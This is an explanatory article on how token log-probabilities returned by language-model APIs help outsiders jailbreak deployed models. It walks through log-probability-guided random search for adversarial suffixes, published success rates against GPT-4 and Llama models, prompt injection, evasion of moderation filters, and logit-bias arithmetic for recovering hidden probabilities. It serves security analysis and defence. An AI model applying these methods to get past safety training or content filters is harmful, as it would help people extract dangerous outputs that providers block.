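# Token log-probabilities and the security of deployed language models

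## What log-probabilities are and who can see them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. Most users see only the text. Some application programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to send requests to a hosted model, also return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities or logprobs. Developers use them to gauge how confident a model is in an answer. People trying to get around a model's safety training can also use them to see how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

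### From logits to log-probabilities

The last layer of a model produces one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Vocabularies are large: Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, give 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the whole list into probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary, the probability of token $i$ is

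$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

and its log-probability is the natural logarithm of that:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}$$

Suppose a model has only four tokens in its vocabulary and has just read a request that it might decline. The exponentials of its four logits add up to 172.22, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probability of the corresponding token.

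| Token | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 5 | 148.41 | 86.18% | −0.149 |
| Sure | 3 | 20.09 | 11.66% | −2.149 |
| The | 1 | 2.72 | 1.58% | −4.149 |
| Well | 0 | 1.00 | 0.58% | −5.149 |

The log-probabilities are the logits minus a constant, 5.149, so the differences between tokens stay the same. "Sorry" is 2 higher than "Sure" in both columns, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely. Two common API settings change the logits before the softmax. Temperature divides every logit by a number the user picks; a high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. Logit bias adds a number to the logits of particular tokens. A bias of 2 on "Sure" would make it as likely as "Sorry", at 49.4% each.

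A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and less likely tokens have more negative values. The scale makes differences between very small probabilities easy to see. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand will still almost never appear in the text, but its log-probability rises from −13.8 to −11.5. The log-probabilities of the tokens in a reply add up to the log-probability of the whole reply. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide for developers, uses log-probabilities in a classifier of news headlines. Given a headline about a tennis champion making an orchestra debut, the model chose "Art" with a log-probability of −0.028, or 97.2%, and ranked "Sports" second at 1.4%. The guide warns that such figures measure how certain the model is of its choice, not whether the choice is correct.

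### Refusals and jailbreaks

Developers train models to refuse some requests by showing them requests they should decline, together with suitable replies, and then rewarding the replies that graders prefer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the traditional version as a yes-or-no decision about the user's intent and shows how easily it breaks. In its example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a blunter wording that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to multiplying a score for the safety of a reply by a score for its helpfulness, so an unsafe reply gets no reward and an unhelpful one gets little. The model learns to offer general, harmless information where it can and to decline with a reason where it cannot. *ALTSTEER* (2026)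 describes a wider move from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose that disguises the purpose of the request. Others are adversarial suffixes, strings that a search program finds and appends to the request. An attacker can also use prefilling, a feature of some APIs that lets the user write the opening of the model's reply. Another method is to sample the same request many times at different temperatures until the model complies. Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. For example, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the replies.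 The rate depends as much on the judge and the test set as on the attack, so rates from different papers are only roughly comparable.

Refusals are usually recognizable from their first few words. On those 330 instructions, Qi and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and that Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The opening also affects what follows. When the researchers forced the base versions of the two models, which had no refusal training, to start each reply with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. When they forced the refusal-trained versions to start with the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%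 as the number of forced tokens grew.

The researchers call this pattern shallow safety alignment. They compared the trained and base models using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The models differed greatly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that. This is partly because the training material rarely includes a reply that starts to comply and then stops. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once a reply has begun as a refusal, the rest is fairly predictable, so the later tokens teach the model little and training mostly changes the opening. In a model like this, the log-probabilities of a refusing and a complying first token are a good guide to whether the whole reply will refuse or comply.

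That rule is weaker for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled replies from two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The vast majority opened with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even where the model eventually refused, so reading the first token would reveal little about whether the model would refuse. Changing that token still had a strong effect. Forcing a single safety-related token into the first position cut the attack success rate from 49.2% to 20.1% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% on the 8-billion-parameter model.

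Other work finds the turning point elsewhere. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in reasoning models with poor safety scores, the internal refusal signal drops sharply in the last few tokens of the reasoning, just before the visible answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but reports a training method that moves the decision to a later token, after the model has assessed the request. An attacker has to know which token to watch in such models, and an API that hides the reasoning may also hide that token.

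### The ladder of access

The API determines which log-probabilities a user can see. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes this access by the number of top tokens whose probabilities the API returns. If the number is zero, the user sees only text, and if it equals the vocabulary size, the user sees the full distribution. The table adds two access levels, one for the chosen token's probability and one for downloaded weights.

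| Access | What the user receives | What the user can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The generated words | Rough probabilities, by repeating a request and counting |
| Chosen token's log-probability | One number for each token of the reply | The probability of that whole reply, and the model's average confidence in it |
| Top-k log-probabilities | The k likeliest tokens at each position, with their log-probabilities | The gap between two rival openings if both make the list, and a ceiling for every token that does not |
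| Full vector | A log-probability for every token in the vocabulary | An exact comparison of any two next tokens, and all the logits up to a shared constant |
| Downloaded weights | The parameters and every internal state | All of the above for any text, plus gradients and the effects of retraining |

Estimating probabilities by counting sampled tokens is slow. In the four-token example, a thousand samples would place "Sure" at 11.7%, give or take about one percentage point. "Well" would appear about once in every 172 samples, and a token with a one-in-a-million chance almost certainly wouldn't appear at all. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the user sees "Sorry" every time and learns only that it ranks first.

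Top-k access removes most of that work for the likely tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, gives a maximum k of 20 and says that support for parameters differs between models. For a chosen token outside the top 20, the API returns a placeholder of −9999.0. Twenty tokens are a small fraction of a vocabulary of 100,000, but they hold nearly all of the probability when the model is confident. With a k of 2, a user of the four-token model would see "Sorry" and "Sure" and could work out by subtraction that the remaining tokens share 2.2%. The user cannot see a complying token that ranks just below the cutoff.

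In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned the complete logit vector. Even a complete vector covers only one position in the text. To score a reply that the model did not give, the user must also be able to supply the opening tokens of that reply, which prefilling allows.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights avoids that restriction and can also compute gradients. A gradient lists how fast a chosen output changes as each input or parameter shifts slightly. Gradients let a search program estimate which changes to a prompt are worth trying before it tries them, whereas log-probabilities only let it score changes it has already tried.

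Researchers use the usual labels for these levels inconsistently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use "black-box" for access to outputs alone, "grey-box" for access that includes log-probabilities, logits or some internal states, and "white-box" for full access with gradients. They tie the three levels to the standards of "appropriate" access for outside evaluators in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Carlini and colleagues, however, apply "black-box" to commercial models whose APIs returned log-probabilities. A claim that an attack works with black-box access may therefore assume access to log-probabilities as well as text.

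### Closed models and open weights

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a closed-weight model as one that people can reach only through an API or similar means. The provider of such a model decides whether to return log-probabilities and how many. The APIs that Liu and colleagues compare range from returning no probabilities to returning the top 20. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, such as Llama or Gemma, and read every logit, regardless of what a company hosting the same model returns through its API.

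Many experiments on log-probabilities use models with open weights, and outsiders can't always repeat them on closed models. Qi and colleagues could measure KL divergence token by token because they had the parameters of Llama and Gemma. Their results help explain how refusals work, but an outsider could not repeat the measurement on a closed model that returns only text. Carlini and colleagues first tested their method for extracting part of a model on open models such as Pythia and LLaMA, where they had complete logits. For OpenAI's commercial models, they had to reconstruct the logits from top-k log-probabilities and logit bias, which took extra queries.

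### The threat model

The attacker considered here is an outsider with an ordinary API account who wants an answer the model would refuse to give. The attacker can write prompts, change any settings the API exposes and see whatever it returns. They don't know the target model's parameters, but they can run open-weight models on their own machines. This definition excludes employees, people who steal model weights and evaluators with special access.

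The attacker also has a limited query budget. Providers charge by the token and cap the rate of requests, and they may close an account whose traffic looks suspicious. Carlini and colleagues count tokens and queries separately because tokens determine an attack's price and queries determine its duration, and an attacker can sometimes reduce one by increasing the other. Their attacker wants part of the model, while Liu and colleagues' attacker wants training data. Both have the same kind of account as a jailbreaker, so the papers' findings about what an API exposes also apply to jailbreaks, but their success rates do not. A jailbreaker may also have to get past separate filters on prompts and replies, as well as getting the model to comply.

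The trade-off for the provider is that each increase in access to log-probabilities gives every user, including attackers, better measurements from fewer calls. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities let evaluators estimate a model's capabilities and tendencies directly, without relying on repeated sampling. Attackers benefit in the same way, because log-probabilities can show whether a refused attempt nearly worked or never had a chance, even when the text of the refusal is identical.

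## How log-probabilities guide the search for a jailbreak

An attacker who can see how close a refused attempt came to succeeding can search for a jailbreak systematically. They start with an input that fails, make a small change, and check the log-probabilities to see whether it helped. A program can repeat this thousands of times. This is an optimization problem in which the goal is to find the input that maximizes a chosen number.

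### The objective

A harmful request has a vast number of possible harmful answers, and any of them would satisfy the attacker. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's ideal objective as the combined probability of all those answers. In practice there are far too many to add up, so attackers instead use the probability that the reply begins with a particular compliant opening. This works to the extent that a model that starts to comply keeps complying, as models with shallow safety alignment tend to do.

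Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the text the attacker adds to it, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the compliant opening. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{s \in C} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $C$ is the set of texts the attacker is willing to try, such as all strings up to a certain length. Each term is the log-probability of one token of the opening, given everything before it. Researchers often put a minus sign in front of the sum, call the result the loss and minimize it, which comes to the same thing.

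The first token usually matters most. Suppose the three tokens of a stock opening have log-probabilities of −11.5, −0.2 and −0.1. Nearly all of the −11.8 total comes from the first token, because the other two are very likely once the first is in place. The simplest attacks track only the first token, which also means the attacker doesn't have to score text that the model did not write.

An attacker could try to make refusals less likely instead of making compliance more likely. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DSN that does both. Suppressing a single refusal token is a poor objective by itself, because a model can begin a refusal in several ways, and "Sorry" may become less likely only because "Unfortunately" has become more likely. The paper also lists attacks that leave the prompt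 unchanged and use the logits to steer which tokens the model picks. Those attacks require control over how the model generates text, whereas searching for a better prompt requires only an API that returns the relevant log-probabilities.

### Random search

Random search is one of the simplest ways to raise such a score. The program adds some text to the request, sends it to the model and records the log-probability of the target token. It then replaces a randomly chosen part of the added text with random tokens and measures again. If the log-probability rose, the program keeps the change; otherwise it returns to the previous version. It repeats this until the model complies or the query budget runs out. The method is much older than language models. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it and cites a 1963 paper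 by Leonard Rastrigin.

This procedure needs no gradient because it only compares two numbers. Gradients are also less useful for text than for images. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace a token whole, and a gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a replacement. The best-known gradient attack on language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, then measures the effect of each one and keeps the best.

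Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* that only the shortlisting step requires access to the model's weights. The measuring step works equally well through an API that reveals the score. They tested how much the gradient contributes by attacking Vicuna 7B, an open-weight model. An improved version of GCG needed about half as many measurements as the original to reach the same success rate. With random replacements instead of the gradient, the improved version needed more measurements but still beat the original by about 30%.

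Random search can get stuck at a point where no single change helps, even though a combination of changes would. The attacker can then restart from a different text. Hayase and colleagues instead keep the 128 best candidates found so far, so the search can continue from another candidate when one gets stuck. Neither method helps much if every candidate scores equally badly, so most successful attacks begin with a text already designed to weaken the refusal.

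### What one query is worth

Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability of a compliant first token from one in a million to one in 100,000, as in the earlier example, or from −13.8 to −11.5 as a log-probability. An attacker can see the improvement with one query if the token is among those the API returns.

Someone with text-only access would have to wait for the token to appear in a reply. With 1,000 samples at the new probability, the chance of seeing it even once is about 1%.

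| Probability of the compliant token | Log-probability | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | 0.1% | about 3,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | 1.0% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | 63.2% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | −4.6 | over 99.9% | about 300 |

Even if the token appeared, that would be only weak evidence that the change had raised its probability. If the probability were still one in a million, 300,000 samples would include the token at least once about 26% of the time. The attacker would need more samples to tell whether the probability had risen, and would have to repeat the sampling for every change they wanted to test.

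Log-probabilities help most at the start of a search, when every attempt ends in the same refusal. Once the compliant token appears in one of every hundred replies, an attacker can estimate its probability by counting, though this is slow. A search that begins with a well-designed prompt may start near that point, where log-probabilities add less.

The same scale gives a rough idea of how long a search takes. Raising a probability from one in a million to one half adds 13.1 to the log-probability. If each change that the program keeps adds 0.1 on average, and it keeps one change in fifty, the search needs about 131 improvements and 6,600 queries. Those two rates are invented for illustration, but the total is of the same order of magnitude as the query limits in published experiments.

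### The 2024 attack on leading models

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) showed how well random search worked on the models of the time. The researchers took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset, and wrote a prompt template by hand, sometimes adapting it to the target model. They then ran random search on a suffix for up to 10,000 iterations per request to maximize the log-probability of a compliant token such as "Sure". GPT-4 judged the replies.

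For several models, they reported the attack success rate both with the prompt template alone and with search added, which separates the effect of the search from that of the template.

| Target model | Prompt alone | Prompt and random search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | not needed |

On Llama-3-8B, the prompt alone never succeeded, so every success depended on the search. On GPT-4 Turbo, the search raised the number of successful requests from 14 to 48 out of 50. GPT-4o complied with 36 requests without any search, and with the other 14 only after a search guided by log-probabilities. GPT-3.5 complied with all 50 when given a fixed prompt, so hiding its log-probabilities would not have prevented any of the successes.

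The 100% success rate is based on 50 requests, so the true rate on similar requests could be as low as 94% at the usual 95% confidence level. The rate also counts a request as a success if any one of the inputs sent for it worked. The search could send thousands of inputs for one request, so nearly all of them could have failed.

Andriushchenko and colleagues reported the same 100% rate on other models, including Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and three sizes of Llama-2-Chat. They also attacked R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist GCG. Despite its training against suffixes, R2D2 was still very sensitive to prompts that contained examples to imitate. The researchers conclude from such cases that an attacker has to adapt to each model, because a template that fails on one may work on another. Claude models returned no log-probabilities, so the researchers used transferred prompts or prefilling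 on them.

The same kind of random search can also be used to inspect models, because it can optimize any score that an interface returns. The researchers ran it over a restricted set of tokens to find trojan strings, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model by tampering with its training data, and won first place in a trojan-detection competition.

### Forcing an exact string

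Hayase and colleagues set the stricter goal of making GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI text-completion model, write particular harmful strings word for word. The string's log-probability directly measures success because the target is the complete output, not just an opening that might lead to a harmful answer. The attack also needs no judge, since anyone can check whether the model wrote the string.

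Their attack used a second model to save money. At each step, Mistral 7B, an open-weight model running on the researchers' own hardware, scored 8,192 candidate changes, and only the best 32 went to OpenAI's model for an exact measurement. The researchers also stopped scoring a candidate once its running total showed it could not beat those they had already kept, which cut the cost by about 30%.

The researchers allowed up to $1 in API charges for each of 574 strings. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of them for at most 10 cents each and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents, and the whole experiment cost $80. With an adversarial prompt of 20 tokens, the success rate was 97.9% for strings of 20 tokens or fewer and much lower for longer ones. The researchers then doubled the prompt length and the budget for 39 longer strings on which the attack had failed. It succeeded on all 39, at an average cost of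 41 cents.

Part of the success came from the starting text. The researchers began with a string designed to elicit the target, which worked without any search in 161 cases (28%). When they tried random starting strings on the first 20 targets, the attack succeeded only twice. They contrast this with attacks on image classifiers, where the starting point barely matters.

A separate experiment on open-weight models shows that a closely related model could not replace scores from the target itself, at least for the demanding task of eliciting an exact output. The researchers used Vicuna 13B to guide an attack on the smaller Vicuna 7B. Strings optimized entirely on the larger model never made the smaller one produce the exact target output. When the researchers could also score candidates on the smaller model, the success rate was 38.8%.

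In the commercial part of the experiment, the researchers used OpenAI's API, which at the time returned the five most likely tokens. They used logit bias to make other tokens appear among those five. OpenAI blocked this method in March 2024, so the costs in the paper describe one model under the API rules of early 2024.

### Later tests

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues re-ran the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, using its customized starting texts and 50 AdvBench requests. The search raised the success rate from 8% to 100% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0% to 100% on Llama-3.1-70B, and from 54% to 100% on GPT-4 Turbo. On the newer GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the rate only from 28% to 56%.

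The researchers suggest that pushing the model towards an affirmative opening may itself trigger its defenses. A simpler reason may also be that the log-probability search had too few iterations. They report a budget of 200 queries for the experiment. If that limit applied to this search as well as to their own method, it had a fiftieth of the iterations that the 2024 paper allowed. The researchers' own text-only search reached 98% on the same model, so the log-probabilities were not the best guide available.

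The starting rates also show how hard it is to compare papers. GPT-4 Turbo complied with 28% of requests before any search in the 2024 experiment and with 54% in the 2025 re-run. The re-run used two different judge models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini, and the model behind the API may also have changed.

Zhang and colleagues also applied log-probability search to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model is processing for someone else. On 56 test cases, the search raised the success rate from 23.2% to 76.8% on GPT-4o and from 32.1% to 85.7% on GPT-4o mini. They counted an attack as successful only if the model carried out the malicious action, such as sending an email, so these figures are less open to dispute than those that depend on a judge's opinion of whether text is harmful.

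*REPRO* (2026) lists second-hand results for the same attack on a different test set, the 100 requests of JailbreakBench. Success rates range from 89% to 93%, somewhat below the original 100%, and the targets are older models. *REPRO* also notes that the method needs access to log-probabilities and up to 10,000 queries per request.

Testing an attack without the feedback is another way to see how much the feedback contributes. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 19 attacks when the attacker sees only text. One of them, Adaptive, appears to be the 2024 attack with its prompts replayed and no search against the target. With 15 queries per request, it succeeded on 9% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 7% when the requests were sent without an attack. On Llama-2 it succeeded on 2%, a lower rate than without an attack. The full attack had reached 100% on both models.

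The prompts still worked on some models, with success rates of 100% on Llama-3 and 44% on Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that a good template can often succeed without log-probabilities from the target. These results are only roughly comparable with those from 2024, because Luo and Han used a different judge and different requests, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o against the published attack in the meantime.

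The principle also extends to models that choose between fixed options. *JevBreak* (2026) describes an attack on a decision model that returns a label and a probability for each option. The attack assembles a suffix from a menu of 625 combinations and uses the returned probabilities to refine it, with a limit of 256 calls for each pair of record and chosen wrong answer. The API rounds its probabilities, so the chosen answer's probability often appears as 0.00. The attack ranks suffixes in two stages so that the search can continue when this happens.

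The October 2025 re-run appears to be the latest published test of log-probability search for jailbreaks on commercial models, so how well the method works against the strongest models of 2026 is unknown. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives some idea of how those models respond to other adaptive attacks. Its strongest method, a tree search that uses feedback from earlier attempts, succeeded in 5.02% to 8.75% of attempts on three Anthropic models. These are rates per attempt, so they are not directly comparable with the share of requests that eventually succeed. The attacks did not use log-probabilities, which Anthropic's API did not return when Zhang and colleagues tested it.

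### A compliant opening without a harmful answer

A rising log-probability means the model has become more likely to start its reply in a certain way, but the rest of the reply may still not be what the attacker wanted. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw off-topic answers after a compliant first token, and Zhu and colleagues measured how common such failures are.

In one study, researchers used GCG, which optimizes for the same kind of reply opening as random search, to make 800 attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and labeled the replies by hand. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model. As the log-probability of the target opening rose, outright refusals became rarer, but the overall failure rate stayed above 80% because the models gave incomplete or unfaithful answers instead. For example, one reply began by promising to help, then treated a request about a weapon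 as a question about gardening.

The researchers then prefilled the compliant opening, which guarantees the outcome that the search optimizes for. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than before. In this experiment at least, a better optimizer would have helped little, because the compliant opening often did not lead to a successful jailbreak.

Newer models seem more likely to start complying and then correct themselves. Gemma-2 nearly always did this when it resisted an attack, whereas Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have received deeper safety training, which would weaken the link between the first token and the rest of the answer.

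A better choice of opening can restore much of that link. Zhu and colleagues selected openings that each model was relatively likely to produce and that led to complete answers when prefilled. With these as targets, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%. The log-probabilities were still useful, but the attacker first had to find suitable openings, which took extra work and access to models without safety training that could supply candidates.

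Automatic judges can overstate how often a jailbreak succeeds. Zhu and colleagues found that common judges counted incomplete and sarcastic replies as successes, which raised the measured success rate on Gemma-2 from a true 10% to nearly 40%. *JailMeter* (2026) responds to this kind of error with a stricter test, which counts a reply as a success only if it reflects the malicious intent and answers the original question completely. The judge in the 2024 attack was a different model with different instructions, so these findings don't show whether its rates were inflated or by how much, but they make any rate based on an unchecked judge less certain.

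### Missing and noisy readings

An API that returns only the top 20 log-probabilities omits a compliant token ranked 21st or lower. Whether a rare token makes the list depends on how the model divides probability among the less likely tokens. If the most likely token has a probability of 99.9%, the others share 0.1%, and a token outside the top 20 can have at most a twentieth of that 0.1%, or one in 20,000. The token in the earlier example, at one in 100,000, could therefore be missing.

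A more confident refusal makes rare tokens easier to see. If the most likely token has more than 99.98% of the probability, a token at one in 100,000 is certain to be in the top 20, because too little probability is left for 19 other tokens to outrank it. For a token at one in a million, the threshold is 99.998%. Rare tokens are harder to see when the model spreads its probability over many different openings.

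While the target token is not on the list, the attacker cannot tell a helpful change from a useless one. A handwritten template can solve this by making the token likely enough to appear on the list before the search begins. The attacker can also switch to a different compliant token that is already on the list, although it may be a worse predictor of the rest of the response.

The log-probabilities that an API returns can vary between identical requests. Hayase and colleagues sent one prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct 1,000 times with fixed settings and found that the log-probability of an eight-token target varied with a standard deviation of 0.068. They could not identify the cause. The log-probabilities of the best and worst candidates in their search usually differed by at least 3, so they saw no need to correct for the noise.

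Noise of that size would be negligible in the example of a token becoming ten times as likely, which changes the log-probability by 2.3. It matters more for small improvements. If a change adds only 0.05, comparing one reading before with one after would wrongly show a decrease about 30% of the time, assuming the noise follows a bell curve. The attacker can average repeated readings, but halving the noise takes four times as many queries.

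### Filters outside the model

The target's log-probabilities describe what the model would write, but contain no information about separate filters that a provider runs before or after the model. Luo and Han distinguish input guards, which screen the prompt, from output guards, which screen the prompt and reply together. A search could raise the probability of a compliant opening to nearly 100% and still produce nothing usable if an output guard blocks every answer.

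Random search also tends to produce text that an input filter can detect, because its suffixes look like strings of unrelated tokens. The filter can measure a string's perplexity, which is computed from log-probabilities and shows how improbable the string is as ordinary language. Hayase and colleagues acknowledge that a perplexity filter would detect their attack in its existing form, though they expect that an attacker could adapt.

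The same kind of search works against a content filter that returns its scores. OpenAI's moderation service returned a score for each category of harmful content, and Hayase and colleagues searched for suffixes that lowered the sum of those scores. After 2,000 requests, they found a single 20-token suffix that kept 99.2% of 554 harmful strings from being flagged. About a third of the strings in the full set were not flagged even without a suffix. In a related test on Llama Guard, an open-weight filter, suffixes tailored to each string succeeded 87% of the time after 320 queries.

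Those experiments attacked the filters alone. To get an answer from a protected model, the attacker needs a single input that works against both the model and its filters, and a change that helps against one may hurt against the other. If the provider keeps the filter's scores private, the attacker learns only whether each message got through, so the early part of the search against the filter resembles the text-only case.

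### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models add a different kind of noise, because the first token of the visible answer depends on reasoning that the user may not see. With $r$ for a chain of reasoning, the probability that the attacker would like to know is an average over all possible chains:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Each query samples one chain of thought and returns the log-probability of the answer given that chain. The next query may sample a chain that leads to the opposite conclusion.

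Suppose nine in ten chains of thought end in a decision to refuse, after which a compliant opening has a probability of one in a million, while after the tenth its probability is 50%. The overall probability is about 5%, or −3.0 as a log-probability. But nine in ten readings will be −13.8 and the tenth will be −0.7, so no single reading is close to the true value.

Now suppose a change to the prompt doubles the share of favorable chains from 10% to 20%. Comparing one query before the change with one after will show no difference 74% of the time, an improvement 18% of the time, and a decline 8% of the time. To detect the improvement with the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the attacker needs about 200 queries for each version of the prompt. An attacker who sees only text and counts compliant openings needs about 430.

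These figures come from an invented example, in which log-probabilities cut the number of queries roughly in half. In a model without hidden reasoning, a single log-probability reading could replace hundreds of thousands of samples. When the model does use hidden reasoning, an attacker would keep more of that advantage if most reasoning chains led to similar log-probabilities, and would lose it if the API returned no log-probabilities for the answer.

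## Recovering hidden log-probabilities, and what they reveal about the model

Until March 2024, users of OpenAI's API could find the log-probability of a token below the top-k cutoff by using logit bias to push it onto the returned list, then removing the effect of the bias with simple arithmetic. Researchers could do this for every token in the vocabulary, and they used the resulting values to recover part of the model.

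### The logit-bias identity

Write $z_i$ for the logit of the target token, $z_m$ for the logit of the most likely token and $S$ for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. In an ordinary query, the two log-probabilities are

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log S, \qquad \log p_m = z_m - \log S$$

The user then repeats the query with a bias of $b$ on the target. The bias also changes the sum, from $S$ to $S'$, so both log-probabilities move:

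$$\log p'_i = z_i + b - \log S', \qquad \log p'_m = z_m - \log S'$$

The user doesn't know $S'$, which depends on thousands of logits that the API does not return. Subtracting one biased value from the other cancels it and leaves $z_i - z_m + b$. The same subtraction in the ordinary query gives $z_i - z_m$. Combining the two gives

$$\log p_i = \log p'_i - \log p'_m + \log p_m - b$$

The target's log-probability equals its biased log-probability, minus the top token's biased log-probability, plus the top token's original log-probability, minus the bias. The user chose the bias and can see the other three terms.

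Suppose the top token has a probability of 98%, the target has a probability of one in a million, and the user gives the target a bias of 15. The bias multiplies the target's weight by $e^{15}$, or about 3.27 million, which makes the target 3.34 times as likely as the top token.

| Token | Original probability | Original log-probability | Biased probability | Biased log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
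| Top token | 98% | −0.020 | 23.0% | −1.472 |
| Target | 0.0001% | −13.8 (not returned) | 76.6% | −0.267 |
| All others | 2.0% | – | 0.5% | – |

The identity gives −0.267 + 1.472 − 0.020 − 15, which recovers the original −13.8. The bias only has to bring the target onto the returned list while the top token is still there, so a list of two tokens is enough.

The method is faster when the API returns more log-probabilities per query. If it returns five, each query reveals four hidden ones, with the top token as the reference. A complete vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes 25,000 queries. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) used the same identity to score jailbreak attempts.

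In *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, Finlayson derives a version that needs no reference token, only the target's biased value. This version is less robust to rounding. With a bias of 100, the largest OpenAI allowed, the target in the example would have a probability so close to 1 that a computer would round it to 1, and the original value would be lost. The top token's log-probability would be about −86.2, which rounding would not erase, so the version with a reference token would still work.

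OpenAI has since stopped the bias from affecting the returned log-probabilities. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reported that since March 3 the bias had still changed which tokens the model chose but not their log-probabilities. *llm api probs*, a web article that rederives the identity, now opens with a notice that the method no longer works for this reason. Neither source is official, but Carlini and colleagues, who had reported the weakness to OpenAI, give the same date for its response. In the example, the second query would now return the top token's original −0.020 and no usable value for the target. Even if the bias made the model choose the target, the API would return only the placeholder that OpenAI uses for chosen tokens outside the top 20.

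### Recovery from the choice of token alone

If an API returns no log-probabilities but still accepts a logit bias, users can recover them from the model's choice of token. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, set the temperature to zero and looked for the smallest bias that makes the model pick the target token. That bias equals the gap between the target's logit and the top token's. In the example, the model would switch at a bias of 13.8. A binary search halves the remaining range with each query, so 14 queries would narrow it from 0–100 to a width of less than 0.01. Repeating the search for every token gives all the gaps, and the softmax converts them into probabilities.

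Carlini and colleagues compared several recovery methods by how many queries they used and how precise their results were. They measured precision in bits, the number of binary digits on which the recovered and true values agree, so each extra bit halves the error.

| What the API returns, alongside a logit bias | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Top token as reference | 0.25 | 23.0 |
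| Top log-probability only | Small change in the top token | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token only | Search over several tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The method in the second row works even when the only bias the API allows is −1. Lowering a hidden token's logit by 1 raises the top token's probability slightly, by an amount that depends on how likely the hidden token was. The increase is tiny for an unlikely token, which is why the precision is poor.

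Hiding the log-probabilities therefore meant that recovery took about 15 times as many queries and lost some precision, but it was still possible. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of queries per prompt would rise from 25,000 to 370,000. Removing the logit bias had a stronger effect, and providers that did not offer the setting, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable to the attack.

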